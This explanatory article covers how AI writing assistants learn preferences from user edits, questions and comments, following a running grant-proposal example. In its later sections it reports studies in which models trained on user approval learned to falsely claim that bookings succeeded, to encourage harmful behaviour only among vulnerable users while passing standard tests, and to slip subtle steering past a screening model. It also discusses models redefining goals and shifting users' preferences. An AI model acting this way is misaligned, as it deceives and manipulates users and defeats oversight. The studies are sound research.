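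To test whether ordinary behaviour contains improvements, the researchers used records of 16 students using Google to answer questions. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list, and human assessors rated the relevance of the results. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The improvement persisted even when the researchers had secretly reversed the order of the original results. This evidence comes from clicks, though, and an edit to a proposal can change many more things at once.

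Later work extended the method. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied it to robot movements and required the user to improve the result only on average, so an occasional bad edit does no lasting harm. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) showed that the original method is one case of a more general method for learning from corrections, with the same bound. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) dropped the assumption that the system knows every feature the user cares about, and let users add features by criticising examples. Without a feature for "sounds like me", for example, a system could never learn the ecologist's tone from her edits alone.

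### One edit with two explanations

In round four, the system writes the section on expected results as 240 words of prose, and the ecologist turns it into a bulleted list of 120 words. She may have wanted bullets or a shorter section. She may even have wanted bullets and regretted losing detail.

Each version can be described by two features, bullets (0 for prose, 1 for bullets) and brevity (0 for 240 words, 1 for 120). Three sets of weights match the three explanations: 2 and 0 if she wants only bullets, 0 and 2 if she wants only brevity, and 3 and −1 if she wants bullets but dislikes the loss of detail. In each case, her version is worth 2 more than the system's. If the system treats the edit as a pairwise choice, all three sets of weights give the edit a probability of 88%, so it does not change the probabilities the system assigns to the three explanations.

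The coactive update gives both features a weight of 1, so the next section will also be a short list. If she really wants detail, that list is worth 2 to her, and a longer one would be worth 3. She may then lengthen it, which lowers the weight on brevity to 0 and begins to separate the two preferences. The system could spare her this second edit by asking a question instead. For three possible questions, the table shows how likely she is to pick the first option and how much the system can expect to learn from her answer if it considers the three explanations equally likely. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

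| Question | Wants only bullets | Wants only brevity | Wants bullets and detail | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bullets or long prose? | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| Long bullets or short bullets? | 50% | 12% | 73% | 0.20 bits |
| Long bullets or short prose? | 88% | 12% | 98% | 0.53 bits |

The system should ask the last question, because it makes her choose between bullets and brevity. The first only repeats her edit. The second is weaker because she would have no clear answer if she cared only about bullets. If she picks the long bullets over the short prose, she is unlikely to care only about brevity, and the second question can then help show whether she also misses the detail.

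The same choice follows from a rule in Stanford's lecture slides on elicitation. The rule scores a possible comparison as log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx), where x is the difference in features between the two options and Σ describes the system's remaining uncertainty about the weights. The edit has already reduced the system's uncertainty about bullets and brevity together, so the rule gives a higher score to a pair in which one rises while the other falls. A system can still need many well-chosen questions. The slides report that one learning to drive in a simulator needed 30 comparisons to follow its lane and 70 to avoid collisions.

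The system could also learn more from the original edit by assuming that she considered all four combinations of form and length. She would then have chosen short bullets with probability 44% under either of the first two explanations but only 26% under the third, since long bullets would have suited her better. That counts against the third explanation, but only if she considered long bullets. Turning prose into a list drops many connecting words, so the shorter length may be a side effect she never thought about.

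### Three training signals from one edit

A company that runs a writing assistant may have thousands of such edits and can use them to train the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, studies this problem in two phases. In the first, a developer has a log of n examples, each with a context x, a response y from an existing model π_ref, and the user's edited version y′. The developer trains new models on this log, which may come from one person or many. In the second phase, a model answers T new requests, and the aim is to minimize the total edit cost.

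Each edit provides three kinds of training signal. The edited text is a demonstration of what to write, the two versions form a preference pair, and the size of the change is a cost. Each signal has its own objective:

- Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), maximises the average of log π(y′ | x). The model learns to write what the user ended up with.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It maximises the average of log σ(τ · log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − τ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]), where σ is the logistic function. The model learns to favour the edited version over its own.
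- Reinforcement learning from cost first fits a function that predicts how much editing a response will need. It then trains the model to minimise f̄(x, y) + τ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Here f̄ is deliberately pessimistic: it is the highest cost that any function consistent with the log would predict.

The setting τ, which the paper writes as β, controls how closely the new model stays to the old one.

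Each method discards some of the information in an edit. When the ecologist turns her 240 words into a shorter list, imitation doesn't use the original text, and DPO doesn't use the size of the change. Edit size shows that she changed a lot but not what was wrong. None of the three methods can show from that one edit whether she wanted bullets or fewer words. A large log of edits can, if it also includes edits that change only the format or only the length.

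### What the proofs assume about users

The main assumption is the balance equation. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user turns y into y′, then

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

where π* is the ideal model. If the ideal model would write version B four times as often as version A, the user must be four times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A. Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever draft the user receives, she has at least some probability γ of turning it straight into the best response.

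It follows that each round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance between the model's output and the ideal. If γ is 0.25, at most three quarters remains. The preference pairs also follow the Bradley–Terry model, with expected edit cost in place of utility, which justifies using DPO on them.

The balance equation is a strong assumption, because some edits take much more effort than others. Suppose the ecologist deletes a paragraph on the history of beekeeping 40% of the time when the system includes it, but would write one only 5% of the time when it is missing. According to the equation, the ideal model leaves the paragraph out eight times as often as it includes it. But the ecologist may delete more often than write only because deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes half an hour.

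The ideal model is also defined by edit cost: π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / τ), where c is the expected amount of editing. This can differ from the model that writes the best proposal, unless the user edits responses more when they are worse by her standards.

### The trade-offs between the methods

With enough examples, a model trained by imitation learns to reproduce the user's edited texts, but more data cannot close any gap between those texts and what the user wants. The bound on the model's error includes a term that grows with (1 − γ) · D, where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one. If D is 0.4, this product is 0.04 for a user with a γ of 0.9, who usually fixes everything at once, and 0.36 for one with a γ of 0.1, who fixes a little at a time.

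DPO does not have this limit because it learns that the edited version is better than the original without assuming that the edited version is good. But it relies on the balance equation and needs a log varied enough to compare the models it might learn. The less varied the log, the more examples it needs.

Learning from edit cost does not require the balance equation or a minimum γ. It works best when edit cost is simple to predict and the original model produces good responses often enough for some to appear in the log. All three methods need about four times as much data to halve the error that can still be removed.

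Imitation can overcome its limit if the developer repeats the process. In an appendix, Misra and colleagues analyse a system that collects edits, trains on them, deploys the new model and collects edits to its output. Each cycle removes at least a fraction γ of the remaining distance, apart from errors in learning, but needs more edits than the one before. With a γ of 0.25, the number of edits needed grows by a factor of about 1.8 per cycle.

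### Choosing among trained models

Because the best method depends on the user, Misra and colleagues train several models and choose among them during use. One of them uses a combined objective, in which the developer adds the imitation and DPO losses together before training (EarlyEnsemble). The choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines: the system must find the best option while paying for every try. Their procedure (LateEnsemble) uses each model once, and from then on picks the one with the lowest value of

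C / N − α · √(log t / N)

where N is how often the system has used the model, C is the total edit cost so far, t is the number of the current request, and α, unrelated to the one in coactive learning, sets how much the system explores.

For example, suppose one model's drafts have needed an average of 40 words of edits over ten requests, and another's 50 words over three. At request 14, with an α of 30, the first scores 24.6 and the second 21.9. The system picks the second, which has the lower score, because three requests are too few to rule it out. The procedure needs only the size of the edits and no further training, but it doesn't reveal why a model does badly. In a ten-round proposal, trying each of three models once would take three of the ten rounds.

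The experiments used two simulated writing tasks, summaries and emails, which Gao and colleagues had built to test their own method, CIPHER. The model in training was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a larger one, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on an assigned list, while a "weak" user acted on only some of them each time. The logs contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each type of user. Every trained model then wrote 200 responses for the strong user. The table gives the average number of changes per word of the model's response, so 0.5 means one change for every two words.

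| Method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation behaved much as the theory predicts. For summaries, it nearly halved the amount of editing needed when it learned from the strong user, but hardly helped when it learned from the weak one. Also as predicted, DPO did better than imitation in both tasks when learning from the weak user's log. The theory does not explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training did when it learned from the strong user. DPO and the combined objective also tended to produce models that repeated the same text until they reached the length limit,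 so the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring.

The abstract's claim that the ensembling procedure outperforms methods that use one kind of feedback is too strong for the bandit. The bandit was not the best method in any of the four settings, and it did clearly worse than DPO for emails with the strong user's log. Its advantage was that it never did very badly. The paper measures this by the largest gap to the best method, which was almost the same for the bandit (0.159) and the combined objective (0.161). The average costs in the table suggest a clearer advantage, with largest gaps of 0.08 for the bandit and 0.15 for the combined objective. The ranking on the paper's measure was the same when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time.

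The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from cost, which they found hard to implement, so the experiments do not test the third theorem. They measured only edit cost. Nobody rated the quality of the emails and summaries, and the researchers leave a study with people to future work. The averages also hide cases where the model applied the wrong preferences. For one article, the assigned preferences were "inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis", but the model trained on the combined objective wrote a list of questions and answers, a style the user wanted for a different kind of article.

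### Comments and instructions

Written comments can resolve an ambiguity that edits leave open. If the ecologist had written "easier to scan as a list" beside her bullets, the system would not have needed to ask about them. Users can also name features that the system had not considered, which is the purpose of the critiques in coactive critiquing. But if the ecologist writes "reads like a press release", she has described a problem without giving the fix, and the system has to work out which drafts would satisfy her.

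A literal reading of an instruction is often not enough. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Their account captures this reasoning by treating an instruction as a choice among those the person could have given.

Suppose the ecologist writes "shorten the methods". Taken literally, this fits both halving the section and removing it, but if she had wanted it removed, she could have written "cut the methods". Suppose also that the right outcome is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and that she expects a literal reader to pick at random among the outcomes that fit her words. With a β of 4, she writes "shorten" with probability 88% if she wants the section halved and 12% if she wants it removed. If the system starts with even odds, it can then be 88% confident that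 it should halve the section. This result again depends on the assumed options, because the system is overconfident if she never thought of writing "cut".

### When channels disagree

By round six, the ecologist has edited, commented, answered questions and stopped the system once. If these signals are independent given her utility function, the system can multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each channel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources leave less doubt than either alone when each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. However, most sources about the same situation leave similar ambiguities, so feedback from several situations may help more. For the bullets, an edit to a passage that was already short could give the system more information than another edit to a long one.

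Jeon and colleagues add that the type of feedback a person chooses to give is itself evidence of what they want. When the ecologist stops the system, she has also decided not to correct the timeline, which suggests she thought it was beyond repair. A system can also choose which type of feedback to request. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. For the proposal, that would mean asking her to write one paragraph in the first round and to choose between two drafts in later rounds.

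Multiplying the probabilities from comments and edits goes wrong when the two conflict because the system has misunderstood at least one of them. Suppose the ecologist keeps writing "keep it short" but adds detail whenever she edits. The system's model gives her comments a probability of 0.98 if she wants a short text, 0.1 if she wants a medium one and 0.001 if she wants a long one. Its model of edits has the same figures in reverse. Multiplying them makes the system 84% confident that she wants a medium length, although the comments alone favour short over medium, and the edits alone favour long over medium, by almost ten to one. She may instead have written "keep it short" only because the foundation's guidelines say so. One warning sign is that the combined evidence has a probability of only 1% even under the best explanation, that she wants a medium length.

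Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a system should become less certain when the evidence about what a user wants conflicts. In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually picked cheaper ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The assistant should recognize that she might want any of the four, including the two compromises, and ask her before booking.

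They set out four requirements for combining two sources. The system should allow for each source being right about some features and wrong about others, and for trade-offs between the two. It should give similar weight to the behaviour that each source recommends. Where both recommend the same behaviour, it should go ahead. If the ecologist's comments and edits both call for a plain style, the system can write plainly without asking, and ask only about length.

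No method they tried fully met all four requirements. Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for utility functions that would lead to behaviour between the two recommendations. It struck a good balance in a toy environment, but they did not test it with people. The last requirement also conflicts with the first, because the more a system trusts two sources that agree, the less protected it is when both are wrong. For example, the ecologist's comments and edits may both be wrong about a passage that the ecologist never read.

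## How a system can change the preferences it is learning

A passage that the ecologist never read is one place where the goal a system has learned can differ from hers. There are four main ways in which the two can come apart:

- Wrong inference: she deletes a faulty sample-size calculation, and the system concludes that she wants no calculation at all.
- Stale inference: she asks for a formal tone in round two. Before round seven, an officer at the foundation tells her that plain writing does better, and she changes her mind, but the system keeps writing formally.
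- Unnoticed faults: the passage on data storage promises to publish the addresses of the farms. She hasn't read it, so she hasn't objected, and the system treats it as approved.
- Preference influence: the system fills its drafts with stock phrases such as "nature-based solutions". She deletes them at first, but by round nine they look normal to her and she leaves them in.

A system's influence on a user's preferences is harder to catch than a wrong or stale inference, which a good question can correct, or the promise about the addresses, which a careful reader can find. If the system asked the ecologist in round nine whether she minded the stock phrases, she would truthfully say no, so its estimate of her current preferences would be accurate.

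### When the user changes her mind

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep up with genuine changes in what users want. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the users mentioned the events without stating the new preferences. One user liked Socratic discussion but wanted direct advice after she became a chief executive. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

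All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than random guessing. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. Two of the newest models did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Their main difficulty was therefore working out what the event implied rather than finding it.

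Some caution in updating is reasonable. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a change of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six ratings. A model that knows only that an event has happened should therefore usually assume that the old preference still holds. Its errors are harder to excuse when later conversations also reveal the new preference, as they did in some of the histories.

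A test should also include users whose preferences don't change, or a system could do well by assuming that everyone's do. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives about 10% of its simulated users no preference changes and varies how openly the others signal their changes.

One remedy is to lower the system's confidence over time. Suppose the system is 95% sure in round two that the ecologist wants a formal tone, and assumes a 5% chance in each round that she switches between formal and plain. Without new evidence, its confidence falls to just over 90% after one round, 86% after two and 74% after six. Using the earlier figures for rework and questions, asking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the system should check again after two rounds.

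### Faults the user does not notice

Edit cost records only the faults that the user corrects. If a draft contains F unwanted words and she notices and deletes a share q of them, then

recorded edit cost = q × F

unwanted words left = (1 − q) × F

Below are four possible drafts of the same section of the proposal.

| Draft | Unwanted words | Share she notices | Recorded edit cost | Unwanted words left |
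|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| D | 40 | 12.5% | 5 | 35 |

Drafts A and B have the same edit cost, although A ends up clean and B keeps 30 unwanted words. A system that has been writing drafts like B can halve its edit cost by writing half as many unwanted words, as in C, or by making them half as noticeable, as in D. Training on edit cost rewards both equally, even though D leaves the ecologist with a worse text than B did. A system can end up at D without intending to deceive her, because smooth, confident prose makes faults harder to see, and so does a draft so long that she stops reading closely.

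The proofs by Misra and colleagues exclude this case because they assume the user always has some chance of fixing everything at once, and a user who can't see a fault has no chance of removing it.

The ecologist could use a method from her own field to estimate how many unwanted words she misses. Ecologists estimate a population's size by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose she marks 10 unwanted words in draft B, a colleague who knows what she wants marks 8 without seeing her list, and 2 words are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 2 = 40. This estimate will be too low if both readers tend to miss the same words, for example because neither reads the passage on data storage.

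### Whose standards should count

For preference influence, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Like an assistance game, it has states s, actions a and reward parameters θ. Here, though, θ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her judgement, and it can change:

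T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This rule gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state θ, and both can depend on the system's action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so a person can judge the same action differently once θ changes. A system influences her if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. By his original standards, each showing is worth −100. Once he believes the theories, each is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, what the system should do depends on which standards count:

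- Current standards: the system adds up Bob's judgement at each moment. The first showing costs 100 and each later one gains 100, so influencing him pays from the third step on.
- Final standards: Bob judges everything by the views he ends up with. Influencing him pays even if there is only one step, because he then approves of the showing that changed him.
- Initial standards: the system leaves Bob alone if he starts out uninfluenced. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and if he loses the belief by chance, it restores it.

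Judging by a person's initial standards can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. The system keeps encouraging him because it considers only his original ambition.

Adding up the ecologist's edits over ten rounds uses her current standards, since she edits each draft by the standards she has in that round. Suppose that if the system wrote in her own style, she would edit 12 words per round, or 120 in all. If it sticks to stock phrases, she deletes 40 words in the first round, 25 in the second, 10 in the third, and 2 in each of the other seven as she gets used to them, for a total of 89. Over three rounds, her own style requires fewer edits, at 36 words against 75. From the seventh round on, the stock phrases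 have the lower total.

Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple class of models in which the user has two possible cognitive states. If changing the user's state leads to a higher long-run average reward than the system can achieve without the change, a system with a long enough planning horizon always gains by influencing the user. Shorter horizons do not solve the problem, because the system then ignores delayed harm. For example, a recommender that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait even though clickbait destroys the user's trust.

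They examine eight objectives in total, and the other five also have problems.

| Objective | How it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the standards the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving those standards, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained | Uses current standards, but forbids any change in how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
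| Myopic | Uses current standards for the next step only | Still rewards influence that works at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | Uses one set of standards that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Acts only if every set of standards the person could come to hold rates the result at least as good as having no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

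The last objective would have blocked the paragraph of advice for farmers. By the ecologist's round-five standards, the proposal was better without that paragraph, and she would have sent it that way if the system had not intervened. Under this objective, the system is therefore not allowed to show her the paragraph if it predicts that the paragraph will change her mind.

The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a student who dislikes statistics until a tutor teaches her some, and few people would object to the tutor. Carroll and colleagues note that the same influence can look desirable when only the story changes. Their examples are tiny and assume that the system already knows how people's standards change, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

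### Steering what one learns

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it also has an incentive to learn whichever goal is easiest to achieve. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so loses it a point whichever career is right, because 9 is still more than 1.

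They call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if no choice of actions can change, on average, what the learner ends up trying to maximise:

Σ P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that the learner considers possible after h. The same must hold from any point partway through a history.

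Suppose the system is 70% sure that the ecologist wants her methods first. Her answer to a neutral question would move it to 100% or 0%, but its average confidence would stay at 70%. Now suppose it asks, "Shall I keep the methods up front, as strong proposals usually do?" and 90% of people in her position would agree, including everyone who really wants methods first. If the system treats a yes as proof, its average confidence rises to 90%. If methods first is easier to write, the system gains by asking leading questions. A system that allowed for the wording would be only 78% sure after a yes, and its average confidence would stay at 70%.

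A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. Its probability for each reward function R must then satisfy

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ stands for each way the world might be. An assistance game with a fixed θ meets this condition if the assistant's model of the person is right, because her answers are then only evidence about something already settled.

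Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. White and black remain equally likely to be the colour it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easy.

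A riggable learner may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained one in a small grid world where both parents would answer "doctor" if asked. It collected the banker's money without asking either parent. The money was worth 4.9 by the learner's own uncertain standards, but −0.1 by the doctor's standards, which it predicted it would learn if it asked. A writing system might avoid asking about the sample-size calculation for a similar reason, since the answer could only mean more work.

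Their remedy is to have the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under some fixed default policy. In their illustration, this is the reward that people would have written down and put in an envelope an hour later if they had never switched the agent on. An agent built this way went straight for the doctor's goal and scored 0.9. For the ecologist, though, the remedy would mean serving the standards she would have reached on her own, which would again leave out the advice for farmers. The researchers concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Joint writing is such a process, since each edit can revise the goal.

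### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on user approval. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each cycle, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the model on both before the next cycle. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky behaviour and political questions.

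When all the users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour emerged within a few cycles. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged people to drink, steal or become violent if they said they wanted to. In the booking setting, the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This is an extreme case of the unnoticed fault, because the users could not see the failed booking.

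In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable, and these users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training. Averages are a poor safeguard against this, since a similar fault in a writing tool with 1,000 users would affect 20 people and barely show in the average edit cost.

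Two remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only a little but made the model look better on the standard tests. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful often helped more, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying and instead talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

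Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming, because the model exploited flaws in how users gave feedback and did not necessarily change what they wanted. Their study is therefore better evidence about unnoticed faults and flattery than about preference influence. The model came closest to influencing preferences in the advice setting, where it left out the drawbacks of risky behaviour and so made users more likely to go ahead. But the researchers had built in the assumption that users who went ahead would enjoy it and give higher ratings, which they admit is unrealistic. They used no real users, and the largest model they trained had 27 billion parameters. The results show that such training can produce targeted harm, but not how common it is. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a commercial product, after it showed related behaviour by flattering users too much.

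### Drift in long conversations

A person's standards can drift even if the system only aims to agree with her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who is unsure about some fact. In each round, she voices an opinion at random, with a probability equal to her current confidence in that opinion. A flattering chatbot then gives the reply that most increases her confidence in the opinion she voiced. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

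In a simplified version, the ecologist starts with even odds on whether reviewers prefer a proposal that opens with the decline of bees. In fact they prefer one that opens with the methods. Each piece of evidence she hears doubles the odds of the view it supports, and a chatbot that always flatters her supports whichever view she favours. She favours the wrong view in the first round with probability 1/2. If she does, she favours it again in the second round with probability 2/3, and if she does so then, in the third with probability 4/5. She therefore has a 27% chance of becoming 89% sure of the wrong view after three rounds. An impartial source that was right two-thirds of the time would have only a 4% chance of giving her three misleading pieces of evidence in a row.

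The model is about beliefs rather than tastes, but in joint work beliefs can change preferences. If she becomes convinced that reviewers want bees first, she will want them first too.

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, suggests another mechanism. A system infers more from a message than the words state. Its replies reflect those inferences and stay in the conversation, where they affect how it reads the next message. Over time, its reading depends more on the history and less on the current message. If the ecologist writes "leave the summary alone" in round nine, a system that has rewritten it eight times may take this as a request for a better summary. Yao adds that the user may meanwhile feel better understood. The paper is conceptual, and its main case is an imagined conversation about a work report. A developer could test the idea by giving a model the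 same instruction with and without the earlier rounds and comparing how often it complies.

### Telling help from manipulation

Good collaborators change people's minds, and so do good teachers and therapists. Carroll and colleagues note that this influence may be the main reason to use an educational or therapeutic system. It may also be unavoidable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that asking about preferences is itself an intervention. They cite psychological research that found people value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So when the ecologist picks one of two drafts in round three, picking it may strengthen her preference for that draft.

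Kanwal and Tran want preference changes to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation, and empowering for the person. Here is how some criteria like these apply to three changes in the ecologist's preferences. In the third, the system persuades her to include school visits by listing their benefits without mentioning that the foundation does not pay for them.

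| Criterion | Advice for farmers | Stock phrases | School visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The change is small compared with having no system | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| She has true reasons, with nothing important left out | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| She agreed beforehand to this kind of influence | Passes if she asked for ideas | Fails | Fails |

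Her approval afterwards cannot distinguish the three cases, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Limiting how much her preferences can change gets two cases wrong, because it would block the advice for farmers and allow the stock phrases. The quality of her reasons distinguishes the cases best, but someone has to decide what counts as important, and the system usually has more information than she does about what it left out. Whether she agreed beforehand is easier to check, but a broad request such as "suggest anything" could also cover the school visits. The model by Carroll and colleagues cannot express such an agreement directly, because it does not include preferences about how one's own preferences change.

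A developer can also look for a pattern across many suggestions. Including advice for farmers makes the proposal harder to write, while accepting stock phrases makes it easier. If a system's suggestions mostly shift users towards whatever is easier to produce, the developer has reason to suspect that it has learned to steer them.

### Safeguards for a shared objective

Dutta and colleagues point to language models that failed at a goal and redefined it as an easier one. They propose three safeguards against such manipulation: the user's preferences prevail in a conflict, the system must clearly communicate any change to the objective, and a separate monitor agent alerts the user to changes the system did not communicate clearly.

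Giving priority to the user's preferences works when the ecologist and the system openly disagree. If the system suggests school visits and she doesn't want them, they stay out. But once the system has influenced her preferences, she no longer disagrees with it, so by round nine the rule doesn't protect her from the stock phrases. It would protect her better if her written requests stayed in force until she explicitly withdrew them. If she had written "no jargon" in round one, leaving the phrases alone later would not cancel that request.

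Announcing changes works for the advice for farmers, because the system can say that it has added an aim and ask whether to keep it. The stock phrases are harder to announce, because the objective didn't change at any single moment. Announcements also help only if she reads them. If she reads only a quarter of them, she will miss the rest, just as she misses unwanted words.

Dutta and colleagues specify that the main system must be unable to manipulate the monitor, but they do not explain how to ensure this. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a second model screened the training data, partly tests the idea. The second model caught overt harm well but often missed subtle steering, which the model in training learned to do. A monitor that only alerts the user would not directly push the system to evade detection, but it could do so indirectly if alerts led her to give the system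 lower ratings and a developer trained the system on those ratings.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 4 of every 100 revisions make an undisclosed change to the objective, and the monitor catches 3 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 96. The ecologist receives about 13 alerts, only 3 of them real, and may soon stop reading them. A dated list of aims and requests, noting who proposed each, would make real alerts easier to recognise. It would show her that the system proposed the advice for farmers in round six, that she approved it, and that nobody ever withdrew the "no jargon" request.

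## Tests with simulated users and assigned preferences

To check whether a system has learned that the ecologist dislikes stock phrases, a researcher has to know that she does. But the ecologist may never have said so, and by round nine it may no longer be true. Most researchers avoid this problem by writing the preferences themselves. They give a language model a short description of a style, tell it to edit drafts until they fit, and hide the description from the system they are testing. They can then compare what the system inferred with the description. They can also run hundreds of rounds cheaply and test every method on the same user, which is hard with a person because she remembers the last method. The drawback is that a simulated user's preferences are fully specified from the start and can be stated in a line.

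### Learning a style from edits

Gao and colleagues tested their method, CIPHER, this way in a framework they call PRELUDE. Each round t starts with a context x_t, such as an article to summarise. The system infers a description f_t of what the user wants and writes a response y_t. The user then edits it into y′_t according to a hidden preference f*_t. The goal is to keep the total edit cost low across all rounds. There is no separate training period, so early mistakes count too.

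CIPHER handles a round in five steps:

1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the most similar earlier contexts, either one or five of them.
2. If it has found five, a language model merges the preferences inferred for them into one short description.
3. The model writes a response with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the response.
5. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the model which preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

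Step five has the exception because a model given almost no edits infers that the user has no preferences. But under the same rule, a draft the user never read would count as confirming whatever description produced it.

GPT-4, a model from 2023, both played the user and wrote the drafts. In the summarisation task, the researchers assigned a different preference to each of five kinds of text. For example, the user wanted news articles retold as stories for young children, encyclopedia pages as bullet points and film reviews as questions and answers. A second task used four kinds of email. The system saw each text without being told its kind. In each of 200 rounds per task, the researchers first asked GPT-4 whether the draft suited the preferred style, and had it rewrite the draft only if it answered no. Without that question, it edited every draft, even those that already fitted.

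The table shows total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are older language models that convert the contexts into numbers.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, learned from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits copied into the prompt (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
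| CIPHER with five contexts (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER with five contexts (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| System told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

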